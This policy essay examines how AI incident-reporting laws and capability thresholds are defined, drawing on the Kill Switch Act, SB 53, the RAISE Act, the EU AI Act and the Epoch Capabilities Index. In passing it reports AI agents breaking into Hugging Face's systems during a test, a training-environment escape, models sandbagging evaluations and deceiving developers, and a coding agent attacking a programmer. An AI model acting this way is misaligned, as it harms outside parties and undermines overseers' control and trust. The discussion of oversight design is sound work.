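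The opposite reading starts from the purpose of the exclusion, which is to let developers provoke bad behaviour where it can't hurt anyone, without filing a report each time they succeed. That purpose no longer applies once agents are inside another company's live systems. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody had structured what the agents did there. On this view, the exclusion covers only what happened inside the test environment, so what the agents did outside it can be a covered incident.

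The exempting interpretation fits the bill's wording slightly better, but the broader one makes much more sense as policy. If the Secretary chose the broader one, the company would have to comply while it contested that reading. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. Otherwise, the September escape from an OpenAI training environment would be easier to count than the July breach, even though it was smaller, because the bill excludes testing but not training.

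It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. One of the two models in the breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Broadband Breakfast takes covered systems to be those offered to third parties, which would exclude the research model. But the bill's definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing, and the requirement to offer "such technology" to others appears in the definition of a covered company. If a company qualifies through its commercial products, the bill might therefore cover every system it runs that is expensive enough to qualify, including those only the company uses.

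The revenue test makes the broader interpretation more attractive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach, came out in the summer of 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, every new model would be exempt from the bill until the calendar year after its release, and the newest models are usually the most capable. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered systems would be more sensible. The bill would then cover Sol, and probably the research model too.

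Even then, the breach would have to fit one of the four clauses. Nobody had told the agents to shut down, and nobody has reported deaths or damage on the scale of $100 million. The loss-of-control clause fits best. OpenAI could argue that the agents pursued the goal it had given them, a high score on a hacking test, and that only their methods were unintended. But the clause's examples, such as altering safety restrictions without permission, suggest that the drafters also had unintended methods in mind.

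The June case fits the definition less well. Someone showed officials how to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. The models had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused any known damage, and the demonstration was a kind of red-teaming. If the bill had been law in June, the government would probably still have needed its export controls.

### California, New York and the European Union

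Lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, so state laws and general statutes governed the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

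In both states, four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.
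- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The table compares the definitions as they stood in early December 2026 and also includes the Kill Switch Act.

| Text | Is harm required? | How much harm | Deadline for the report | Consequence | Status |
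|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Under one clause of four | 10 deaths or $100 million | 15 days | Report, and a possible order to slow or shut down | Bill in committee |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | Any death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report only; penalties up to $1 million per violation | In force |
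| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report only; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | "Serious", with no number | Without undue delay, for the most capable general-purpose models | Report only; fines up to 3 percent of yearly sales for violations | In force; enforceable against these models since August 2026 |

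The penalties in the last three rows are for breaking the rules, for example by failing to report. Having an incident is not itself a violation. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and harder to delay. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident. New York's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives 72 hours, which can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding.

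More importantly, when New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, it dropped incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told San Francisco Public Press, for *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, that these could include events that had not yet led to harm. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million, where the earlier text allowed $10 million, and the limit for each later one fell to $3 million from $30 million.

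In these texts, the milder consequence has the less sensitive trigger. One would expect the opposite, since an unnecessary report does little harm. In California, a developer must report a loss of control to the state only if it injures or kills somebody or if the model deceived its developer. Under the Kill Switch Act, a loss of control that injured nobody could lead to a shutdown order.

OpenAI may well have had no duty under SB 53 to report the July breach, even though the breach made it halt work across its research clusters. The law does avoid two of the problems in the Kill Switch Act. It defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not the developer releases it, and its exclusion for evaluations is narrow and applies only to deception. But nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach, so OpenAI would have owed California a report only if the agents had deceived the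 company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how companies interpret these definitions, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and the annual summary will be anonymised. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

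Congress might override both state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would leave stronger state laws in force, but no bill text has followed.

Few governments elsewhere have gone further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law. Prohibitions concern how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

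### A stress test with ten incidents

A definition can look sensible on paper and still miss the cases it was written for. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such failures by building their own set of criteria and applying it to ten incidents. Their framework is for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Assessors can "escalate" an incident for international coordination, issue an "alert" so that others can share information or offer support, or "discard" it. They work through eight criteria in order:

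1. **Causation:** was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? If so, assessors escalate without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
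5. **Harm:** has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly averted incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation. A near miss leads to an alert, as does a non-severe incident that matters across borders. The criteria produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards when applied to the ten cases.

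| Incident | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the immediate-escalation criterion |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss; researchers got in within three minutes |
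| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Excluded as a military use |
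| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Assessed as a cluster of campaigns |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its stories 33 percent of the time |

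The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. Two of the other escalations, for the Grok images and the psychological harm, look less well supported. Gomez and colleagues write that both met the severity criterion once the individual cases were grouped, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. The outcome seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment that harm this extensive must be severe.

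The ricin case shows how much the order of the criteria matters. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but assessors must first decide whether AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that it was, so they rejected the case. An investigator in the first days of a real plot would probably be just as unsure.

A walkthrough like this can prove that a rule misses something, because one example is enough, but it can't show how often that happens. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, with no outside panel to decide independently which cases deserved escalation. All ten cases were prominent enough to have been documented, and the set included no ordinary malfunctions to show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. They acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every risk and that other assessors might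 decide differently. They also ran the cases through their own framework, not through SB 53 or the AI Act. Their criticisms of those laws come from reading the texts, so readers can check them without relying on the walkthrough.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current frameworks that lead officials to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm even for dangers that call for action before harm occurs. All four categories of serious incident in the EU's AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In SB 53, only the deception clause doesn't require it. A developer might see its model explain how to make a weapon, or find that somebody has stolen the weights, and never learn what happened next. The people who later investigate the harm may not know that a model was involved. The developer has the evidence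 but the least incentive to share it, which Gomez and colleagues consider an argument for mandatory reporting.

Some laws and bills also judge each incident separately, even though one fake image may score 2 or 3 on the severity scale while millions of them reach 4 or 5. SB 53 counts only the damage from "a single incident" towards its catastrophic threshold and has no provision for adding related incidents together. It also isn't always clear what counts as a single incident. Agents misbehaved in ten runs of the British institute's July test, and Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen separate events in those runs. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets EU rules for the financial sector, avoids some of these problems by requiring firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

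The third pattern is a legal threshold that nobody can test in practice. Under the AI Act, an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" can be a serious incident. Before a developer could monitor for that, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and work out how an infringement would show up in the developer's data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are far easier to apply, but they exclude a wide range of smaller harms. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall short of both. The financial rules again fall in between, with several modest thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000.

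Finally, a rule designed for events does not work for an ongoing condition. Psychological harm from chatbots, for example, is always happening in many countries at once. If this harm met the trigger, the trigger would always be met and officials would learn to ignore it, but if it didn't, they would never deal with the harm. Gomez and colleagues would instead look for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, which requires continuous monitoring.

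They argue that better triggers will not fix these problems by themselves. A trigger needs a definition that people can apply, and the definition needs data that somebody holds. The Kill Switch Act has this weakness too, since an official can't determine that a model concealed its intentions without agreed evidence of what it intended.

### Reporting from the first case

Public health has long used a trigger that applies before serious harm occurs. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must notify the organisation of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza virus, whether or not the patient recovers.

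This is because officials can learn a great deal from a single case of these diseases. Smallpox no longer circulates, so one patient means the virus has escaped from a laboratory or somebody has released it. Few people are likely to have immunity to a new influenza virus, and each patient can infect others before feeling very ill. If officials waited for a certain number of deaths, the outbreak would be far larger by the time they acted. An international body that receives reports from every country can also see whether similar cases are appearing elsewhere, which a local doctor can't.

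Gomez and colleagues use the same logic for their immediate-escalation criterion. They think a trigger should apply before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely unless somebody acts, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. Stolen weights are the clearest example, because once a thief has copied them, the developer can't get them back or see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt.

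The comparison is limited because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no comparably reliable test exists for loss of control, and a rule as broad as the Kill Switch Act's would produce "first cases" every day. The health regulations list a few diseases by name and apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so nobody has to establish intent before reporting one. An AI law could similarly name a few observable events, such as an agent entering a computer system without its owner's permission, and leave any question of intent to the investigation.

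A notification is also less disruptive than a restriction. It doesn't close a border or ground a flight, although governments sometimes hide outbreaks because they fear that other countries will do both. AI developers would be even more afraid to report if the first report could lead directly to a shutdown. A first-case rule is much easier to justify for reports than for restrictions, and the July breach would have been a reasonable event for a reporting rule to cover.

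## How a measured threshold is chosen and applied

With a metric trigger, officials don't have to argue over whether an event qualifies, but the drafter has to pick a number in advance and defend it. The drafter chooses a quantity, decides who measures it and how, smooths the readings, sets a threshold, allows for error and specifies the response. Economists have taken these steps for the Sahm rule, a recession signal with half a century of data behind it and one well-known false alarm.

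### The Sahm rule

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that the government send households money automatically when a recession begins. Official announcements of recessions come too late to trigger these payments. The committee that dates American recessions announced the one that began in December 2007 a year later. Sahm instead based her trigger on the unemployment rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month.

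Claudia Sahm's rule for triggering stimulus payments compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. A rise of at least half a percentage point suggests that a recession has begun. The averaging keeps one unusual month from triggering the payments, and the half-point threshold allows for the small increases that occur in a healthy economy.

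Sahm could check that threshold against past data, where it identified every US recession since 1970 within months of its start, with hardly any false alarms. Then, on 2 August 2024, the bureau reported July unemployment of 4.3 percent, which put the rise at 0.53 points, but no recession followed. Sahm doubted the signal at the time, because unemployment was rising partly as immigrants and other new workers started looking for jobs. If Congress had adopted her proposal, households would have received emergency payments while the economy was still growing.

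The unemployment figure was accurate, but its connection to recessions had weakened. AI thresholds are more exposed to this problem because nobody can test them against a series of past AI catastrophes.

### What to measure

Drafters of AI rules have mostly considered four quantities. These differ in how early officials can know them and in how much has to happen between the measurement and any harm.

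| Quantity | What it measures | When officials can know it | What still separates it from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing operations used to train a model | Before training starts | The model has to turn out capable, the capability has to be dangerous, and safeguards have to fail |
| Capability index | General ability across many tests | After testing the model | The general ability has to include a dangerous one, and safeguards have to fail |
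| Dangerous-capability test | Success at a particular harmful task, usually simulated | After testing, which can take months | The skill has to work on real targets, and safeguards have to fail |
| Incident count | Reported attacks, accidents or losses of control | After the events | Little or nothing, but people have to notice and report the events |

Training compute gives the most warning, and California and New York use it to decide which models their laws cover. It is also the measure least directly tied to harm. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A model can therefore stay under a training compute limit and still become much more capable.

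Dangerous-capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results can differ from what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a threshold based on those scores would not have detected the increase.

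Incident counts are the measure most closely tied to harm, but they give the least warning. They also depend on reporting, which Bengio and colleagues found too scarce to show how well current safety practices work. In general, a drafter who wants earlier warning has to accept a measurement that is weaker evidence of the danger.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is a compromise between these extremes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that they fit the observed scores as well as possible:

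expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models around that point. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

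The index uses an arbitrary scale on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people.

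The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without that technique had improved by about 6 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

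These scores are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June, a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval covers more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The interval for GPT-5.1, which is very close to the GPT-5 reference point, was about a third as wide. Above GPT-5, the intervals tend to widen as scores rise, which is a problem for a trigger that applies to the best models.

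A model's score can also change after it is published. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and the November newsletter listed Astra at 169. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, and may also revisit its two reference models. Three points are worth about 11 weeks of progress, so a law that set a threshold score would also have to specify a version of the index. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold just because someone had added a benchmark.

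### Whether the index tracks danger

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. They had the two highest scores on the index, but neither met the standard the institute sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. A trigger based on the index could therefore produce a false alarm.

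A threshold based on a general score could also miss a danger. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only to design viruses, for example, might be very dangerous despite a low general score. Even among general models, the overall ranking can differ from the ranking on the relevant skill. Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, which is probably more relevant to hacking.

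A narrower index would help. Epoch AI has separate measures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a drafter worried about attacks on infrastructure should start with the cybersecurity measure. The general index is better suited to dangers that come from broad ability, such as AI systems taking over AI research, and to deciding when to run more specific tests.

### Where to put the line

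A restriction that begins when models reach the feared level comes too late, because models keep improving while officials respond. The drafter has to work backwards from that level. If the index rises at a steady rate, the best model will gain the growth rate multiplied by the response time before the response is complete. Subtracting that gain, and then a margin for error, gives a placement rule:

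trigger level = feared level − (growth rate × response time) − margin for error

Suppose, for illustration, that the feared level is 188, which is 14 points above the November record. If a 5-point gain still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, a model at 188 could complete tasks about seven times as long as Fable 5.2 can. Suppose also that a response takes six months. At 14 points a year, models gain 7 points in that time, so the threshold should be 181.

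That calculation assumes smooth progress, but the best score rises in steps as companies release models. A model at just under 181 would not meet the condition. If its successor scored 5 points higher, as Fable 5.2 did over GPT-6 Astra, it would reach almost 186, leaving officials 2 points, or about seven weeks at the usual rate. Lowering the line by 5 points, to 176, solves this, because the same jump from just under the line would end at just under 181 and leave the full six months. A second jump of that size during the response would still use up most of that time.

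Small changes in the assumptions move the line a long way. The table keeps the feared level at 188.

| Growth per year | Response time | Margin | Trigger level | Position of the November record, 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 6 months | None | 181 | 7 points below |
| 14 points | 6 months | 5 points | 176 | 2 points below |
| 28 points | 6 months | 5 points | 169 | Above the line |
| 14 points | 1 year | 5 points | 169 | Above the line |
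| 14 points | 2 years | 5 points | 155 | Above the line since December 2025 |

The growth rate has to be the one expected over the coming months, which may differ from the past rate. A drafter in the summer of 2024 would have seen progress of about 6 points a year and allowed 3 points for a six-month response. After reasoning models arrived that September, progress sped up to 3 points in about 11 weeks. It could accelerate again if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI.

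It's hard to know whether AI progress has already begun to accelerate. Epoch AI extended its trend to 12 November and expected a best score of 168, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the central trend. But Epoch AI fitted that trend to data from 1 September and has since revised some scores upwards, so the revision may explain part of the gap.

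Response time includes testing the model, confirming the result, hearing objections and changing how companies work. The two-year row covers the case where Congress still has to write the law. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years. A two-year response would have had to start at 155, a level the best models reached a year ago. A government that has already passed the law and trained the inspectors can set the threshold much higher.

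Response time also depends on a company's staffing. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, recalls hearing that a developer with 30 employees might have to stop all its other work to build the required security. Painter has also seen companies hire more security and safety staff after adopting thresholds, because they realise that missing safeguards could one day delay their models. Hiring these staff before any model reaches the threshold shortens the response.

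The index could also lag because companies use models internally before releasing them. If a company had a model three months ahead of its public ones, the threshold would have to drop another 3.5 points, unless testers could score the internal model directly. They probably could. According to a secondary summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

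The drafter must then define what counts as crossing the threshold. The rule could require a model's whole interval to lie above it, or only the central estimate, or only the upper end. OpenAI took something like the last approach in August, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. If Fable 5.2's interval is as wide as Fable 5's was, its upper end is about 177. With a threshold of 176, a rule based on the upper end would already restrict it, but one based on the central estimate would not.

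Averaging works well for unemployment because a recession affects the whole economy, and one unusual month is weak evidence of one. It is less useful for AI capabilities because one sufficiently capable model can be dangerous even if all the others are far behind. Repeating tests on the best model is a better way to reduce noise than averaging its scores with those of weaker models.

None of these refinements helps much if the feared level is wrong. An error of 10 points in that level equals almost nine months of progress. Drafters could narrow the range by checking how success on dangerous-capability tests has risen with the index and estimating the score at which a model would succeed reliably. That would still be an extrapolation, and people who disagree about the danger would disagree about the result. Drafters can't just choose the lowest number, because acting too early also has drawbacks.

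### Gaming the measurement

Developers currently want high scores because customers pay attention to them. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but a developer can still make a model look more capable than it is by training it for particular benchmarks.

Developers already have a reason to want high scores, and a trigger would also give them a reason to want low ones. For a public model, these incentives partly offset each other, because hiding the model's ability would also make it look worse than competitors' models. This check is absent for tests of bioweapons knowledge, on which no ordinary customer wants a high score, and for models that only the company uses.

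AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published by AI forecasters in August 2026, considers a company that trains its model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model a little on similar tasks, since a hidden ability should return quickly. Auditors could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to sandbag. Some of the benchmarks should be private so that developers can't prepare for them. The first two methods require extensive access to a company's models and records, so they wouldn't help an outside institute much if it sees only the finished product.

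The model might also sandbag without anyone at the company wanting it to. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The published interval around a score doesn't cover this, because it describes how consistently the model performed. A model that consistently underperformed could have a narrow interval around a score that is too low. Any allowance for sandbagging therefore has to be added to the margin for jumps. Subtracting 3 more points lowers the example line from 176 to 173, below the November record. Whether the restriction should already be in force then depends on how much sandbagging the drafter expects, which nobody can measure well.

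### Adjusting a restriction to measured capability

The restrictions discussed so far start when a score exceeds a threshold. The AI Futures Project would instead use measured capability to adjust a restriction that already applies. The group wrote its proposals in about a week, in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and calls them tentative.

In one version, the US government sets minimum shares for how developers use their computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the shares. The company would have to publish its safety research, including most of the code, so if it used the safety share to improve its models, it would be giving the results to its competitors.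 Auditors would therefore not need to decide what counts as safety research.

The government would measure the best models, including internal ones, with something like the Epoch index, and adjust the minimum shares based on the results. If models were still improving too quickly, it could raise the customer share. At 100 percent, the company could no longer train frontier models.

This makes measurement errors less harmful. If a score is 3 points too high, the government sets a somewhat wrong percentage, whereas under a fixed threshold the same error could trigger an entire restriction. But AI Futures Project offers no formula for turning index points into percentages. Without one, companies could lobby over every adjustment, and officials would be making better-informed discretionary decisions rather than applying an automatic rule.

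Another version limits which models a company may use to do AI research. It could set a maximum index score, but the group prefers to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent rate of improvement, such models would be about 10 points behind the newest ones. An auditor can check a training date much more easily than a capability, and under an age limit a company gains nothing by making its model do badly on a test. The auditor would still have to recognise when a model was doing AI research.

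The group's ideal is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk in advance. This would address the actual concern most directly and would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it would rest on the assessors' judgment, and the group acknowledges that companies would pressure them and that a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are a cruder measure, but cheating is easier to prove.

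All the forecasters agree that strict limits should be in place by the time AI can fully automate coding, which they define as the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for this run from 2027 to 2030. Some think strict limits would clearly be good today, while others expect little or no benefit from starting this early. They warn that by the time everyone agrees models have reached this milestone, more dangerous milestones may already have passed. The placement rule addresses the same problem by subtracting the response time.

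### How companies' thresholds worked in 2025

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that if-then commitments are a key part of such documents. Few of the companies seem to use the placement rule. Most define their thresholds in words, such as meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and then choose tests as proxies for them. Unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

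Some frameworks included parts of the rule. Google's had "early warning" tests with alert thresholds set below the dangerous level to leave a margin. xAI based its thresholds on public benchmark scores, which outsiders can check but developers can also train for. Magic, a smaller developer, used benchmark scores to decide when it had to run tests for dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible use of an easy, general measurement, since a false alarm only leads to some extra testing.

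The prescribed responses also differed. Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model with a "High" risk and would stop developing one with a "Critical" risk. Other companies promised tighter security or further review.

Several thresholds had practical effects that year. Developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. They added safeguards as a precaution, and several then released the models. The thresholds therefore set conditions for release but did not stop development. It is much less clear whether the safeguards reduced the danger. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks, no standardised external audits, and uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments.

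"Could not rule out" was already becoming a common result because tests were getting too easy. In February 2025, Painter explained that companies mostly argued their models were safe because the models could not yet do serious harm. To support this, a company has to give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models were already doing about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected that companies would soon need other evidence of safety, such as internal controls, and would need to tie their commitments to other conditions, such as incident reports or how much they use AI in their own research.

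### Rewriting thresholds as they come near

A year later, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause after its biology tests had become ambiguous. In terms of the placement rule, the margin for error had grown so large that its models crossed the threshold on a cautious reading but not on a lenient one. Anthropic could have acted on the cautious reading, but it replaced the commitment instead.

Companies can have good reasons to move a threshold. The Sahm rule's false alarm justified a second look, because unemployment was rising for a different reason than in earlier recessions. New evidence can also show that an AI test measures the wrong thing. But a company is most likely to look for such evidence when a threshold is about to restrict it, so the same argument for moving the threshold deserves more suspicion at that point than it would have two years earlier.

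Some advocates of a pause have responded with "retroactive if-then commitments". They ask what a careful person would have promised in 2020, before anyone knew how models would develop. One likely promise would have been to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this argument, companies should act as though they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protection is needed and the companies have put it in place. This would apply even if it were unclear whether a model strictly met the condition, because the purpose was to act when a model looked potentially dangerous.

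The argument is a useful check because people who get used to each new ability may never find the right moment to object. But it is a weak trigger, since nobody agreed to these conditions and someone writing them today knows which ones models have already met. Researchers have also learned since 2020 that a model can deceive its testers in an experiment without being able to do much damage. A promise made that year might therefore have set the threshold at the wrong level, just as a company can when it revises its own.

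Written thresholds with a restriction on amendments would avoid both problems. A law could let a regulator correct a faulty measurement at any time but delay any increase in the trigger level for a year, or bar increases once the best model scores within 10 points of the trigger level. In the example, where the trigger level is 176, the second rule would have barred increases once the best score reached 166, before anyone knew which company would reach 176 first.

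## Why early incidents are hard to establish and interpret

With an incident trigger, drafters don't have to guess a numerical threshold years in advance. But somebody has to establish the facts after a reported incident, usually in a hurry and often from evidence that one company holds. People can disagree about whether the incident happened as described, whether AI caused it, how bad it was, and what it implies about the future.

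### Four questions and four cases

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Security researchers objected that the company had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of code, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Some doubted that hackers could get so much reliable work out of the model, and Anthropic itself wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details.

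The case was new because of the 80 to 90 percent figure, which outsiders had to take on trust, though nobody showed that the campaign was fictitious. Agents have since carried out large intrusions with no human hacker involved, which makes the claim more plausible but can't confirm what happened in 2025.

In Minnesota, nobody disputes that an attack disrupted the water utilities, but a month later investigators still could not say what part AI had played. A victim sees only the commands that reach its machines, and a command from a model looks like one from a person. Speed is a clue, but not proof. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by its intruder in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, day and night, but an ordinary script can be that fast too. The company that hosts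 a model could often establish the model's role from its logs, if it knew to look. But that is not possible when the attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, because only they have the logs.

Hugging Face could not identify its intruder alone. It suspected an AI agent when it disclosed the intrusion, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. Restrictions on commercial models had blocked its forensic work, so its staff analysed the attack with an open model on their own machines. According to The Record, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis.

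The technology outages of November 2026 show how an incident's apparent severity can depend on which failures are counted. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. AI was indirectly linked because organisations were rushing to patch flaws it had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching. Counting all the week's outages would suggest a national emergency, while counting only the one with a reported link to AI would suggest a maintenance job that went wrong.

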